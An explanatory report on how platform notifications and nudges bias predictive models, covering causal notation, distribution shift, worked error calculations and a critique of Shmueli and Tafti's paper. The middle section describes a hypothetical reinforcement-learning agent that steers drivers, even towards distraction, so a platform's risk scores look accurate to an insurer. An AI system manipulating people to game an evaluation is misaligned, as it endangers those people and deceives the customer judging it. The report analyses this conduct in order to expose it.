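# Why a predictive model trained on manipulated user behaviour may fail on users who were not manipulated

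## Prediction, manipulation and the two groups of users

Online platforms use statistical models to predict whether users will buy, click, cancel a subscription or come back tomorrow. They also influence that behaviour through notifications, rankings, prices and recommendations. When a platform has partly caused the behaviour in a model's training or test data, the model can look accurate and still be wrong about people the platform did not influence. The subject draws on machine learning, for methods of building and testing predictions, and on causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with what would happen if someone acted differently.

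For example, a shopping app might use a model to estimate every Sunday how likely each user is to make a purchase in the coming week. During the week, the app sends notifications to the users with the highest estimates, and the next Sunday the developers compare the purchases with the predictions. Some of those purchases would have happened anyway and others happened because of a notification, but both kinds look the same in the sales record.

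Developers can get most of this arrangement ready-made. Google Analytics, which records activity on websites and in apps, computes a "purchase probability", which Google's *[GA4] Predictive metrics* defines as the probability that a user active in the last 28 days will log a purchase within the next seven days. Another help page, Google's *Predictive audiences*, explains how to group the top tenth of users on this measure into an audience of "likely 7-day purchasers", and recommends a follow-up advertising campaign to give them the "last nudge". Firebase's *Targeting Audiences with Cloud Messaging* (2022) describes how apps can also send push notifications to audiences built in Analytics. Google trains its predictive models on event data from websites and apps, so purchases that followed a nudge can become training examples for later predictions.

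### Training, testing and the assumption behind both

A model of this kind is trained on records of past users. Each record pairs features x (recent visits, past spending, items left in the basket) with an outcome y (whether the user bought, or how much). Training searches for a function f̂ whose predictions, ŷ = f̂(x), are close to the recorded outcomes. A flexible enough function can memorise its training examples, so developers first set aside a random part of the records and score the trained model on that part. The error for one user is y − ŷ, and a common overall score is the mean of the squared errors.

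A good held-out score is evidence about future users only if they resemble the held-out ones. Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, call this the assumption of continuity, meaning that the cases to be predicted come from the same underlying processes and environment as the training and test data. Random splitting relies on this assumption but cannot check it, because the training and test sets are drawn from the same data. If notifications prompted a third of the purchases in the training records, they prompted about a third of those in the test records too, so the score does not reveal their influence.

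### Manipulation as a causal term

Here, manipulation means any platform intervention that changes the outcome the model is predicting, whether or not it is deceptive or harmful. Even a reminder that the user asked for counts if it makes a purchase more likely. A dishonest message that nobody reads doesn't count, because it has no effect on the outcome. Users are manipulated if their outcome arose with the intervention in place, and unmanipulated otherwise. Someone who received a notification therefore belongs to the manipulated group even if they would have bought anyway. The definitions below use averages because nobody can observe the same person's week both with and without the notification.

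Ordinary statistical notation has no way to separate seeing that a user got no notification from deciding that the user should get none. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator for this purpose. Let B = 1 if the app sends a notification and B = 0 if it does not. Then E[y | B = 0, x] is the average outcome among users with features x whom the app happened to leave alone, while E[y | do(B = 0), x] is the average outcome if the app left alone everyone with features x. The two can differ. If a marketing manager picks recipients using information that is missing from x, the users left over are a peculiar sample. With this notation three quantities describe the situation:

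- The baseline function, f0(x) = E[y | do(B = 0), x], is the average outcome of users with features x when the app does not manipulate them.
- The manipulation effect, τ(x) = E[y | do(B = 1), x] − f0(x), is the average change that the notification causes in users with features x.
- The manipulation rate, π(x) = P(B = 1 | x), is the share of users with features x who receive the notification.

Suppose 10% of the users who left an item in the basket would buy within the week without a notification, and 16% would buy within the week after receiving one. For these users, f0(x) is 0.10 and τ(x) is 0.06. If the app notifies 80% of them, π(x) is 0.8.

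Statisticians call τ(x) the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, and π(x) the propensity score. In medicine, f0(x) corresponds to the untreated risk, which *Prediction meets causal inference* (2020) describes as the risk in a hypothetical world without the treatment. Many papers write y with a superscript 0 for the outcome without intervention, where this report writes do(B = 0).

Field data show that τ(x) can be large enough to matter. *How push messaging impacts consumer spending and reward redemption in store-loyalty programs* (Bies, Bronnenberg and Gijsbrechts, 2021) analyses an 18-week experiment with 46,504 shoppers, in which a randomly chosen control group received no push messages after the third week. Shoppers on the full message plan spent about 14% more on average. The increase was larger among people who had already been spending heavily before the programme began, so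 past spending, an obvious feature for any purchase model, was related to both ordinary buying habits and the response to messages. The size of the effect is specific to one kind of programme, and the effect may be negative in others, since the paper cites earlier work in which mobile messages backfired.

### Two kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on predictions that alter their own environment, distinguishes two forms of it.

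Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of features while the relation between features and outcomes stays the same. Suppose 3% of the app's new users and 20% of its regular users buy something in a given week, and an advertising campaign raises the share of new users from 50% to 80%. The overall purchase rate falls from 11.5% to 6.4%, but a model that correctly predicted the rate for each group remains accurate.

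Concept shift is a change in how outcomes depend on features. If the app starts notifying everyone who left an item in the basket, the purchase rate in that group rises from 10% to 16%. The users' features are the same as before, so a model that learned the old rate now predicts a rate six percentage points too low.

Manipulation, as defined above, produces concept shift whenever one group of users is manipulated and the other is not. It can also cause covariate shift. For example, a notification that gets people to open the app this week increases the count of recent visits that the model will use as a feature next week.

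### Three situations with different errors

Discussions of the problem often run together three situations in which different things go wrong.

A model may be trained on ordinary data but tested on manipulated outcomes, for example if developers fit it before the app had notifications and test it in the first week after their launch. Its score can then be misleading even if the model estimates f0(x) well, and the error can go either way. Suppose the true figure for the basket group is 10% without notifications and 16% with them. A model that predicts 15% looks almost exact, although it is five points too high for unprompted users, while a model that correctly predicts 10% for those users looks poor. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) warn in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* that standard evaluation underrates a valid model of risk without intervention, because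 its predictions are wrong for the cases that responded to intervention. Shmueli and Tafti study the opposite problem, in which a platform makes its predictions look more accurate by deliberately nudging people towards them before the customer checks.

When the training data contain manipulated outcomes, the model learns the wrong relation for people who are not manipulated, and testing it on a random held-out sample will not reveal the error. Coston and colleagues give the example of child-welfare hotlines, where call workers use risk scores to help decide which reports to investigate. The scores come from historical records, and an investigation can change what happens to a family afterwards. A model fitted to all the records estimates E[y | x], the average outcome under past decisions, but the worker wants to know the risk if nobody investigates. For families whom past investigations helped,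 the score will understate that risk.

The gap can be large. In *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift*, Kim (2025) uses "intervention-driven shift" to mean that the source and target populations differ only in who gets treated. In the paper's simulated data, about three quarters of people receive a treatment that lowers their outcome by 10. At a feature value of 4, the average outcome is 12 for untreated people and 2 for treated people. About 83% of people with that value are treated, so the average in the records is roughly 3.7. A model that fits those records perfectly will therefore predict 3.7 for untreated people, whose average is 12. When Kim cut the odds of treatment to a tenth and then a hundredth of their original level, an ordinary regression no longer matched the outcomes. The simulation is simple, with a constant effect and a correctly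 specified model, so it demonstrates the mechanism but gives little indication of how large the error would be on a real platform.

If the app retrains its model each month on purchases that earlier versions helped cause by selecting which users to notify, there is no single "before" and "after" to compare. Fybish and Susnjak call this an outcome feedback loop. In their example, a lender's model rates an applicant as risky, which leads to a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The outcome then enters the next round of training data. Performative prediction is the wider theory of models whose deployment changes the data they are meant to predict.

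### Gaming, poisoning and drift

Three other problems also involve using a model on data it was not built for. They differ from manipulation in who acts and what changes.

Users game a predictive model when they change its inputs to get a favourable prediction. For example, a shopper who has noticed that abandoned baskets lead to discount codes may fill a basket with no intention of paying full price. Computer scientists study such behaviour as strategic classification, and usually assume that people change their features while the relation between features and outcomes stays the same. Shmueli and Tafti distinguish gaming from manipulation, in which the platform changes the behaviour being predicted. The two can happen together, since the discount codes are themselves a platform intervention.

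Manipulated data differ from poisoned training data, in which an attacker tampers with the records, for instance by using bots to log thousands of fake purchases. Manipulated data contain no false records, because the people listed as buyers did buy. An audit that looks for fabricated or corrupted entries will therefore miss the problem, which is that no column records who received the intervention.

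Ordinary drift is change that would have occurred without the model or the platform, such as a fall in incomes, the opening of a rival or the arrival of the holidays. Fybish and Susnjak class such changes as external, with population ageing as their example from medicine, and distinguish them from internal shifts that follow from a model's own deployment. In the notation above, ordinary drift in buying habits changes f0(x), while a notification campaign can change only the recorded purchases and leave f0(x) as it was. A platform can withhold a notification from some users to see what they would have bought without it, but it cannot withhold the holidays.

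### Whether any user is unmanipulated

One might object that the unmanipulated group is empty, because every feed has some order and every shop page some layout, so the platform influences every user's behaviour. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* makes a similar argument in the related debate over algorithmic amplification, the extra reach that a ranking algorithm gives some content compared with a neutral baseline. The baseline is usually a reverse-chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. But users found many of those accounts through the platform's own recommendations and search results, so the baseline already reflects the platform's past influence. The essay includes a simulation with 100 interchangeable accounts, some of which the ranking favoured for 50 rounds. Measured against the chronological feed after those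 rounds, small continuing boosts gave an amplification ratio below one, as if the favoured accounts were at a disadvantage. Tech Policy Press' *What Will Amplification Mean in Court* adds that chronological order is not neutral in itself, since it rewards accounts that post more often.

All this counts against an absolute idea of neutrality, but the definition of manipulation does not require one. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *Making Amplification Measurable*, accept that no universally neutral baseline exists and conclude that researchers should state which alternative they are comparing with. In prediction, likewise, "unmanipulated" means without a particular, named intervention, with the rest of the platform as it is. Experiments at Twitter, reported in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (2021), defined their control groups this way. One group never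 received algorithmically chosen push notifications, another never received algorithmic emails, and a third never had its notifications passed through a quality filter. Users in the first group were unmanipulated only with respect to those push notifications. Similarly, in medical statistics, the target in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) is the expected outcome if everyone received one specified treatment.

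Whether an intervention should be identified separately depends on where the model will be used. If the app orders its product pages in the same way during training and afterwards, the effect of that order is part of f0(x) and does not harm the predictions. But notifications should be identified separately if a retailer buys the app's forecasts to plan stock for shops that send none.

The objection still applies to some extent where influence lasts. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations and led more of them to follow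 conservative accounts. Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry partly to the accounts people keep following after the algorithm is switched off. It is natural to infer that the influence lasts, but the study does not show this directly, because the two comparisons involve different people.

The definition of an intervention must therefore include its timing. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) does this by defining the prediction as a patient's risk under a whole course of action, such as never starting a treatment, or starting it now and continuing. For a platform, the equivalent distinction is between users who have never had the algorithmic feed and users who had it and lost it. A model meant for newcomers has to be accurate for the first group, while a company that plans to switch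 the feed off for its existing users needs a model that is accurate for the second.

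## How pushing behaviour towards a prediction lowers the measured error

A platform can shrink a prediction error, y − ŷ, by changing either the outcome, y, or the prediction, ŷ. Machine learning researchers try to improve ŷ with better models, better ways of fitting them and more data, and they take the outcomes as given. Shmueli and Tafti ask what happens when a platform changes y instead, by moving users towards values it has already predicted for them. This is steering, which lowers prediction error by changing people's behaviour rather than learning it.

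Their paper in the *International Journal of Forecasting* is theoretical. Its main scenario is fictitious, and it offers no new evidence that any platform pushes behaviour towards its predictions. It contributes a notation that combines prediction with causal intervention, and a formula for the resulting error. The predictive model itself may be sound, since the manipulation affects only the customer's test of it.

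### Selling a risk score

A ride-sharing or social media company wants to sell risk scores for drivers to an insurance company. The insurer expects to buy scores regularly, but first wants to know how accurate they are, perhaps to compare suppliers. The two companies agree to use the rate at which a driver uses the app while driving as a measurable stand-in for risk, and to forecast it over, say, seven days.

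The platform then goes through four steps: train, predict, modify and evaluate. It starts with a model already trained on its own records, or quickly retrains one on drivers in the region that interests the insurer. Next it picks some drivers for the demonstration, which Shmueli and Tafti call the showcase sample, and predicts each driver's app use a week ahead. During the week it varies the number, type and delivery of notifications to move each driver's app use towards the predicted rate. At the end of the week it records the actual rates, calculates the mean squared error and reports it to the insurer, which decides whether to buy.

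The platform can hand over its predictions at the start of the week. This prevents anyone from adjusting them later to fit the results, but it also gives the third step fixed targets.

Shmueli and Tafti suggest that a platform could carry out the third step with reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, tries actions and learns which earn the most reward. The actions would be notifications, and the reward would grow as the gap between a driver's current rate of app use and the predicted rate shrank. Suppose the model predicted that a driver would use the app 35 times in ten hours of driving, and by Wednesday the driver is on course for 28. The agent might send more notifications, or a different kind, and keep doing whatever raised the rate. If the driver went past 35, it would hold notifications back.

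Reinforcement learning suits the task better than a series of ordinary experiments because there are so many combinations of content, format and timing to try. It also learns while it acts and can cope with rewards that arrive late. Shmueli and Tafti point out that Facebook has used it to influence whether users click on push notifications, and that LinkedIn has used a simpler related method to place advertisements. These examples show that the technology exists, but not that anyone has used it to minimise prediction error. Shmueli and Tafti think a data science team could do so through malice, short-sightedness or error. A system can also come to steer users without anyone intending it.

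The scenario makes the large assumption that the platform can raise or lower app use as required. An agent has few chances in a week to learn how one driver responds, and what it learned earlier from other users would probably have served a different goal, such as keeping people on the app.

If the platform did have this power, the consequences could be dangerous. The insurer wants to avoid risky drivers, but during the demonstration the platform benefits when drivers with high scores behave as badly as predicted. The harm falls on people whose risk the model overestimated, because the platform distracts drivers more at the wheel if they would otherwise have used the app less than predicted. Drivers who would have used it more get fewer distractions and are safer as a result. Shmueli and Tafti imagine similar conflicts in which a platform could nudge people with high scores for criminal behaviour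 towards crime, or encourage people scored for susceptibility to Covid-19 to visit crowded places. In a milder case, a delivery company could make its predicted arrival times more accurate by paying drivers to go faster or slower.

### Noise, bias and variance

To see how far manipulation can lower the error, it helps to know what the error consists of when nobody interferes. A trained model depends partly on luck, because a different sample of past drivers would have produced a slightly different model. Let m(x) be the average prediction that the same method would make across all such samples. For a new, unmanipulated driver, the error splits into three pieces:

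y − f̂(x) = [y − f0(x)] + [f0(x) − m(x)] + [m(x) − f̂(x)]

The first bracket is the driver's departure from the average of drivers with the same features, which no model using only those features can predict. The second is the bias, a systematic error that would remain even after averaging the model's predictions over many training samples. For example, fitting a straight line to a curved relation produces bias. The third comes from chance variation in the training sample.

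Squaring the sum gives three squares and some cross-products. The cross-products average out to zero, because individual departures are zero on average and have nothing to do with the training sample, and because f̂(x) equals m(x) on average. That leaves the standard decomposition:

expected squared error = σ² + bias² + variance

The noise σ² is the variance of individual outcomes around f0(x), and the variance term is the variance of f̂(x) around m(x). The bias is f0(x) − m(x), so it is negative when the model overpredicts. Many textbooks use the opposite sign. The squared term is the same either way, but the sign matters once behaviour is manipulated.

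Suppose that drivers, left alone, would use the app 30 times on average in ten hours of driving, and that the average prediction for them is 35. The bias is −5 and its square is 25. If the noise is 64 and the variance is 11, the expected squared error is 100, or a typical error of about 10 uses.

### Adding the manipulation effect

Now the platform manipulates these drivers. Their average outcome becomes f0(x) + τ(x), and the noise around that average may change too, from σ² to a new value σ̃². Shmueli and Tafti repeat the derivation with the manipulated outcome and obtain:

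expected squared error under manipulation = σ̃² + [τ(x) + bias]² + variance

The manipulation effect sits inside the same square as the bias, so the two can cancel. The error is lowest, for a given level of noise, when τ(x) = −bias, that is, when the platform moves average behaviour by exactly the amount the model got wrong. Subtracting the ordinary error from the new one gives the change:

σ̃² − σ² + τ(x) × [τ(x) + 2 × bias]

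If the noise stays the same, the measured error falls only when τ(x) lies between 0 and −2 × bias. For the drivers above, this is a push of between 0 and 10 uses. In the table, the noise stays at 64 and the variance at 11.

| Average push τ(x) | Average outcome | [τ(x) + bias]² | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 28 | 49 | 124 |
| 0 | 30 | 25 | 100 |
| 5 | 35 | 0 | 75 |
| 10 | 40 | 25 | 100 |
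| 12 | 42 | 49 | 124 |

Pushing behaviour away from the prediction raises the measured error, as does pushing it too far past the prediction. If the noise stays the same, manipulation lowers the measured error only when it offsets the model's mistakes, whether by chance or on purpose.

The push that lowers the error also differs between users. Shmueli and Tafti illustrate this with a hypothetical plot in which risk follows a curve as daily driving distance increases, but the model fits a straight line. The platform would need to make drivers riskier at a distance where the line overestimates risk, and safer at a distance where it underestimates risk. Where the line crosses the curve, the model has no bias, so shifting the average risk could only add error, and manipulation would lower the error only by making drivers more alike.

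That last possibility comes from the noise term. If drivers with the same features start to behave more uniformly, σ̃² falls below σ² and the error falls with it. The noise can also increase. If a campaign of notifications excites some drivers and annoys others, the added noise may outweigh any reduction in bias. In the table, a push of 5, which is exactly the right size, lowers the error by 25 points, but a rise in the noise from 64 to 89 would cancel that reduction.

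### When the push follows each prediction

A single average push is a crude tool. The agent in the scenario watches each driver and adjusts as the week goes on, which would let it reduce all three parts of the error. Suppose it moves every driver's behaviour a fraction λ of the way from where it would have ended up to the predicted value:

ỹ = y + λ(ŷ − y), and therefore ỹ − ŷ = (1 − λ)(y − ŷ)

Manipulation multiplies every error by 1 − λ, and every squared error by (1 − λ)². At λ = 0.5 the expected squared error drops from 100 to 25, and the insurer sees a typical error of 5 uses instead of 10. The model has not changed, so if the insurer buys scores for drivers whom nobody pushes, the expected squared error is 100 again.

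The error falls by 75 points, 48 of them from the noise, which drops from 64 to 16. The squared bias falls from 25 to 6.25 and the variance from 11 to 2.75. Most of the apparent improvement therefore comes from behaviour that the features could not have predicted. The final error of 25 is lower than the original noise of 64, which no model with the same features could beat on drivers whose behaviour was not pushed. This is why an implausibly good score is a warning sign, although a buyer who doesn't know the noise level may not recognise one.

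The published formula gives 33.25 for this example, but the correct figure is 25. The average push is 2.5, halfway from 30 to 35, so the middle term is (2.5 − 5)² = 6.25. The formula adds this to the noise of 16 and an unchanged variance of 11. The total is 8.25 too high because the variance falls by that amount.

The discrepancy comes from one step in the appendix. Shmueli and Tafti write f_do(x) for the average outcome under manipulation, and split its difference from the prediction into f_do(x) − m(x) and m(x) − f̂(x). They then set the cross-product of the two to zero, treating f_do(x) as a constant. This is correct if average behaviour under manipulation does not depend on which model training produces. But elsewhere in the paper the platform chooses its intervention based on ŷ, so average behaviour depends on the prediction, including the part of it that is due to chance. Suppose an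 unlucky training sample had led the model to predict 38 for these drivers instead of 35. The platform would then have pulled them towards 38, and at λ = 0.5 their average would have been 34 instead of 32.5.

Without the assumption that f_do(x) is constant, the last term of the formula is the variance of the difference between f_do(x) and f̂(x):

Var(f̂) + Var(f_do) − 2 × Cov(f_do, f̂)

In the example this is 11 + 2.75 − 11 = 2.75, as it should be. The middle term also depends on the average of f_do(x) over training samples, which the push of 2.5 already uses.

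The published formula still holds when the manipulation does not depend on which training sample happened to be drawn, such as when everyone who drives a certain distance gets the same fixed package of notifications. It is also approximately correct when the training sample is so large that the variance is close to zero. Shmueli and Tafti assume near-zero variance in two of their three cases: a flexible model with little bias (such as a deep neural network trained on massive data) and a simpler model with a large bias (such as a linear regression).

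In their remaining case, a small training sample gives the model a high variance, and they conclude that manipulation may bring little benefit because the variance would far exceed any reduction in error elsewhere. This follows from the formula but not from the λ example, in which the variance shrinks by the same proportion as everything else. Their better reason for doubt is practical. A volatile model produces erratic targets, so an agent would take longer to learn how to move people towards them.

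### Purchases, votes and other yes-or-no outcomes

Shmueli and Tafti derive their formula for outcomes on a continuous scale and leave yes-or-no outcomes, such as buying or voting, to later research. They expect that a platform would push each user towards whichever answer the model considers more likely. A short calculation with squared error supports them. If the model gives a group of users a purchase probability p, and a share q of them actually buy, the expected squared error for that prediction is:

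q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

When p is above one half, this falls as more people buy. When p is below one half, it rises.

If users have a natural 70% chance of buying and the model predicts 70%, the expected squared error is 0.21. If notifications raise the purchase rate to 85%, the error drops to 0.15, even though the model now underestimates the rate by 15 percentage points. The error falls because outcomes have become more uniform, and this reduction in noise outweighs the error added by the new bias. The rule that τ(x) must lie between 0 and −2 × bias does not apply here, because with yes-or-no outcomes a change in the average normally changes the noise as well. Checking calibration, meaning whether the predicted rate matches the observed one, would reveal the bias, which is not visible in the overall score.

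For the shopping app's users who left an item in the basket, encouraging a purchase raises the measured error instead of lowering it. A correct prediction of a 10% purchase rate has an expected squared error of 0.09. If a notification raises the rate to 16% and the prediction stays at 10%, the error rises to 0.138. To reduce the error for these users, the app would have to discourage them from buying.

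### What a buyer can learn from the score

Shmueli and Tafti say that manipulation can mask a poor model by hiding high bias, high variance and noisy data. The claim about variance fits poorly with their formula, in which the variance never changes, but the λ example supports it for pushes that follow each prediction. When λ = 1, a model that assigned its scores at random would have an error of zero.

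The masking can also make a worse model look better. If one supplier reports an error of 49 without manipulating users, and another uses λ = 0.5 to bring an error of 100 down to 25, the insurer will choose the worse model. To get the accuracy it saw in the demonstration, it would need the platform's means of manipulation as well as its predictions. Even a buyer with some influence of its own could see a larger error than in the demonstration. At λ = 0.2, the error would be 64.

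Lasting effects from the manipulation would not help much either, because they would be confined to the drivers in the showcase, and the insurer wants scores for other people. The platform could keep the scores accurate by continuing to push drivers towards their predicted behaviour after the sale. Shmueli and Tafti find that alarming in itself, since the insurer would either be complicit or not know that it was buying an artificially altered product.

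They doubt that the true error can be recovered from the manipulated one. The difference between the two depends on the manipulation effect, the bias and both levels of noise. A platform can estimate some of these, including the manipulation effect, but others are difficult or perhaps impossible to estimate. In the λ example, a buyer who sees a reported error of 25 cannot tell from that score alone whether the true error is 25 with no manipulation, 100 with λ = 0.5, or 625 with λ = 0.8.

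Shmueli and Tafti advise buyers to ask for the error that the platform estimated when it tested the model, before any manipulation. That figure is meaningful in the scenario because the model's training and test records came from ordinary behaviour. The platform also does not need to estimate bias and noise separately, since it can measure the total error directly on drivers it does not manipulate. However, the buyer depends on the platform for either number, and Shmueli and Tafti argue that the buyer's own A/B tests (experiments that assign users to different versions at random) are unlikely to expose the scheme.

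A buyer could make the manipulation harder by asking for predictions at several horizons, such as the next day and the next week. Shmueli and Tafti note that this would complicate matters for a platform showcasing its predictions, because pushing behaviour towards one prediction could make another less accurate. Asking for several horizons might therefore be a simple precaution, though it would offer little protection against an agent able to push behaviour towards all the predictions together.

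Better prediction reduces the amount of manipulation needed to reach a given error, though it does not remove the temptation to manipulate. Lowering the error from 100 to 25 requires shifting drivers' behaviour by a typical distance of 5 uses, while lowering it from 36 to 25 requires a typical shift of only 1. Shmueli and Tafti therefore see investment in prediction and investment in personalised manipulation as complementary.

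### The incentive to make predictions come true

The scenario's motive comes largely from *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), in which the scholar Shoshana Zuboff describes how internet companies turn behavioural data into "prediction products" and sell them to advertisers, insurers, political consultants and others. More accurate products are worth more to these customers. Zuboff argues that companies therefore intervene in behaviour to make it more predictable, using nudges, control of a person's immediate surroundings, and rewards that reinforce some habits and extinguish others.

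Shmueli and Tafti also quote the law professor Frank Pasquale on a Facebook service that let advertisers target people by their predicted future loyalty to a brand. Pasquale worried about "self-fulfilling prophecies", because once the company has made a prediction, it has a financial interest in the prediction coming true. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that an algorithm that selects content to maximise clicks can do better by changing users' preferences so that they become more predictable, and that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on. In Russell's example, making users more predictable is a way to get more clicks, which earn the company money even if it sells no predictions.

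These arguments are about motive, and we lack evidence that platforms act on it as the scenario describes. Zuboff's book drew both praise and criticism. Shmueli and Tafti ask only what would follow if a platform chose such a strategy, and do not rely on her condemnation of the industry. The journal published commentaries in the same issue, including Foster Provost's *Ethics and interventions* (2023) and Rob Hyndman's *Forecasting, causality and feedback* (2023), along with a rejoinder from Shmueli and Tafti.

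The incentive may be less general than it sounds. A platform that earns money from sales wants the basket users to buy, and gains from each extra purchase even though it makes a forecast of 10% less accurate. Steering people towards their predictions raises both accuracy and revenue only for some users and products. The incentive to do so is clearest where the customer pays for accuracy itself, as the insurer does.

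The platform may also be unable to push behaviour that far. In the loyalty-programme experiment by Bies and colleagues, push messages raised average spending, but raising an average is much easier than moving each person to a chosen value, upwards for some and downwards for others. At λ = 0.5, the platform would have to shift drivers who average 30 uses, typically by 5 uses and in the right direction each time. A smaller λ is more plausible and would still help a dishonest seller, since λ = 0.1 lowers the error from 100 to 81.

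A dishonest platform might manipulate drivers rather than invent results because manipulation is harder to detect. Inventing results is fraud, and an auditor could discover it by comparing the results with the app's logs, whereas the logs of manipulated drivers are accurate. The insurer might eventually learn from accident claims that the scores were poor, but accidents are rare and have many causes, so that could take years. Manipulation would therefore be most tempting where the demonstration is short, the platform can easily influence the outcome, and the customer can't quickly check the scores on anyone else.

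## What a model learns from manipulated outcomes

In the insurance scenario, the platform trained its model on ordinary behaviour and manipulated only the customer's test. A different error arises when a platform trains a model on records that already contain the effects of its own notifications. This can happen without anyone intending it, and a short argument gives the size of the error:

1. A model that minimises squared error, given enough data and flexibility, predicts the average recorded outcome of users with features x.
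2. If the platform manipulated a share π(x) of those users, that average is f0(x) + π(x)τ(x).
3. Without the manipulation, the average outcome of users with features x is f0(x).
4. The model's predictions for unmanipulated users are therefore off by π(x)τ(x).

A group's average outcome is the best prediction under mean squared error. This error equals the variance of the group's outcomes plus the squared distance between the prediction and the average, and only that distance depends on the model. The average also minimizes log loss, a common choice for yes-or-no outcomes. The formula does not cover models trained to minimize absolute error, because their best prediction is the median.

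To see where f0(x) + π(x)τ(x) comes from, split the users with features x by whether they received a notification. Those who did not are a share 1 − π(x) and average f0(x). Those who did are a share π(x) and average f0(x) + τ(x). Together:

E[y | x] = [1 − π(x)] f0(x) + π(x)[f0(x) + τ(x)] = f0(x) + π(x)τ(x)

Nie and Wager use the same identity to estimate treatment effects in *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2017). They trace the identity to a 1988 paper by Robinson and note that it also holds for yes-or-no outcomes.

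The identity assumes that notifications are sent at random among users with the same features. A marketing manager who picks recipients using information missing from x breaks this assumption. Each recorded outcome is still what the user would have done anyway, plus the notification's effect if the user received one, so the formula remains correct if τ(x) is replaced by the average effect on the users with features x who received notifications. If the manager is good at picking persuadable users, this average is higher than τ(x), and the error is larger than π(x)τ(x).

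Two platforms with identical users will therefore end up with different models if they send notifications at different rates. Schulam and Saria (2017) demonstrated a medical version of this in *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models*. They simulated patients under two treatment policies, trained the same kind of model on each set of records, and compared the risk scores for the same patients. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores differed by 0.083 on average. With a model that explicitly accounted for the treatments, they differed by only 0.001, although this stability disappeared under a third policy that violated the method's assumptions.

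For an unmanipulated user with features x, the expected squared error is σ² + [π(x)τ(x)]². The second term is avoidable, and its overall size is its average across unmanipulated users. A real model also has ordinary estimation errors, which can add to this avoidable error or cancel part of it.

### How the test score can mislead in both directions

Suppose a group of users with the same features open the app 10 times a week on average without notifications and 18 times with them. The variance between users is 4 in both cases. In the notation above, f0 = 10, τ = 8 and σ² = 4.

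If the app notifies 90% of the group, the average in the records is 17.2, and a well-trained model predicts 17.2 for everyone. On the platform's own test data, the expected squared error is 9.76. Noise accounts for 4 of this. The other 5.76 arises because the single prediction is 0.8 too low for notified users and 7.2 too high for the rest. For unmanipulated users alone, the expected squared error is 4 + 7.2² = 55.84.

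| Manipulation rate π | Prediction | Error on the platform's test data | Error on unmanipulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 11.6 | 14.24 | 6.56 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 17.2 | 9.76 | 55.84 |
| 1 | 18 | 4 | 68 |

The model's error on unmanipulated users rises steadily with the manipulation rate, but its test error rises and then falls. When the app notifies everyone, the test error is as low as when it notifies no one.

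The row for a rate of 0.2 is more surprising. The model overpredicts for unmanipulated users, yet its error on them is less than half of what the platform measured. The reason is that the test data mix two kinds of behaviour, which adds π(1 − π)τ² to the error there. This mixture disappears among unmanipulated users, and the squared bias π²τ² takes its place. The change in the error is therefore:

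π²τ² − π(1 − π)τ² = πτ²(2π − 1)

If the noise is equal, this is positive only when π exceeds one half, so the model's error rises only when the platform manipulated more than half of the users with those features. The model is always less accurate for unmanipulated users than it could be, even when its error falls. A developer who pauses notifications for a week and sees the error fall from 14.24 to 6.56 may conclude that the model works well for unprompted users, but a model that had learned their behaviour would have an error of 4.

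The threshold shifts when behaviour is noisier in one group than in the other. If notifications make behaviour more erratic, the model's score can improve on unmanipulated users even at rates somewhat above one half. With yes-or-no outcomes, as the basket example showed, a prediction below 50% has a lower squared error when fewer people buy. Most purchase probabilities are far below 50%, so a model that has learned the effect of notifications will usually score better on people who get none.

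Data from the advertising company Criteo illustrate this. *Budget-Constrained Causal Bandits* (2026) uses a sample of about 1.4 million users from randomised trials, 85% of them in the group that saw advertisements. In that group 0.31% converted (took the action the advertiser wanted), against 0.20% of the control group. The formula gives an overall average of 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.11, or about 0.29%, which matches the rate that *A Large-Scale Empirical Comparison of Meta-Learners and Causal Forests* (2026) reports for the same dataset. A model that predicts 0.29% for everyone is almost 50% too high for people who see no advertisements. Yet its expected squared error is lower for them (about 0.0020) than on the mixed data (about 0.0029).

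A manipulation rate of 85% is realistic, because advertisers keep control groups small to limit lost revenue (*ForTune*, 2024). The size of the effect is less informative, because Criteo's researchers sampled the records unevenly for privacy, so that nobody could deduce the original effect (*The Comparison of Methods for Individual Treatment Effect Detection*, 2019).

### Why the usual remedies fail

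A random test split contains the same share of notified users as the training data, so the model that best predicts the mixture gets the best score. Suppose 90% of users are manipulated, and a developer compares the model that predicts 17.2 with one that predicts 10, the correct value for unmanipulated users. Their test errors are 9.76 and 61.6, so the developer will reject the model that is correct for unmanipulated users.

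The same thing can happen with other measures of accuracy. In *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) study a measure of how often a model ranks someone who had the outcome above someone who did not. They consider an evaluator who wants to know how well models rank untreated people, but averages the results for the treated and control groups of a trial. The evaluator can choose the worse model only if that model's predictions track the treatment effect more closely than the better model's predictions do.

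More data makes the estimate of f0(x) + π(x)τ(x) more precise, but does not turn it into an estimate of f0(x). With a million records, the model in the example would predict almost exactly 17.2. The records don't include what the notified users would have done without the notification, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls such outcomes "logically unobservable". A larger model has the same limitation, because its extra flexibility only helps it fit the average in the records more closely.

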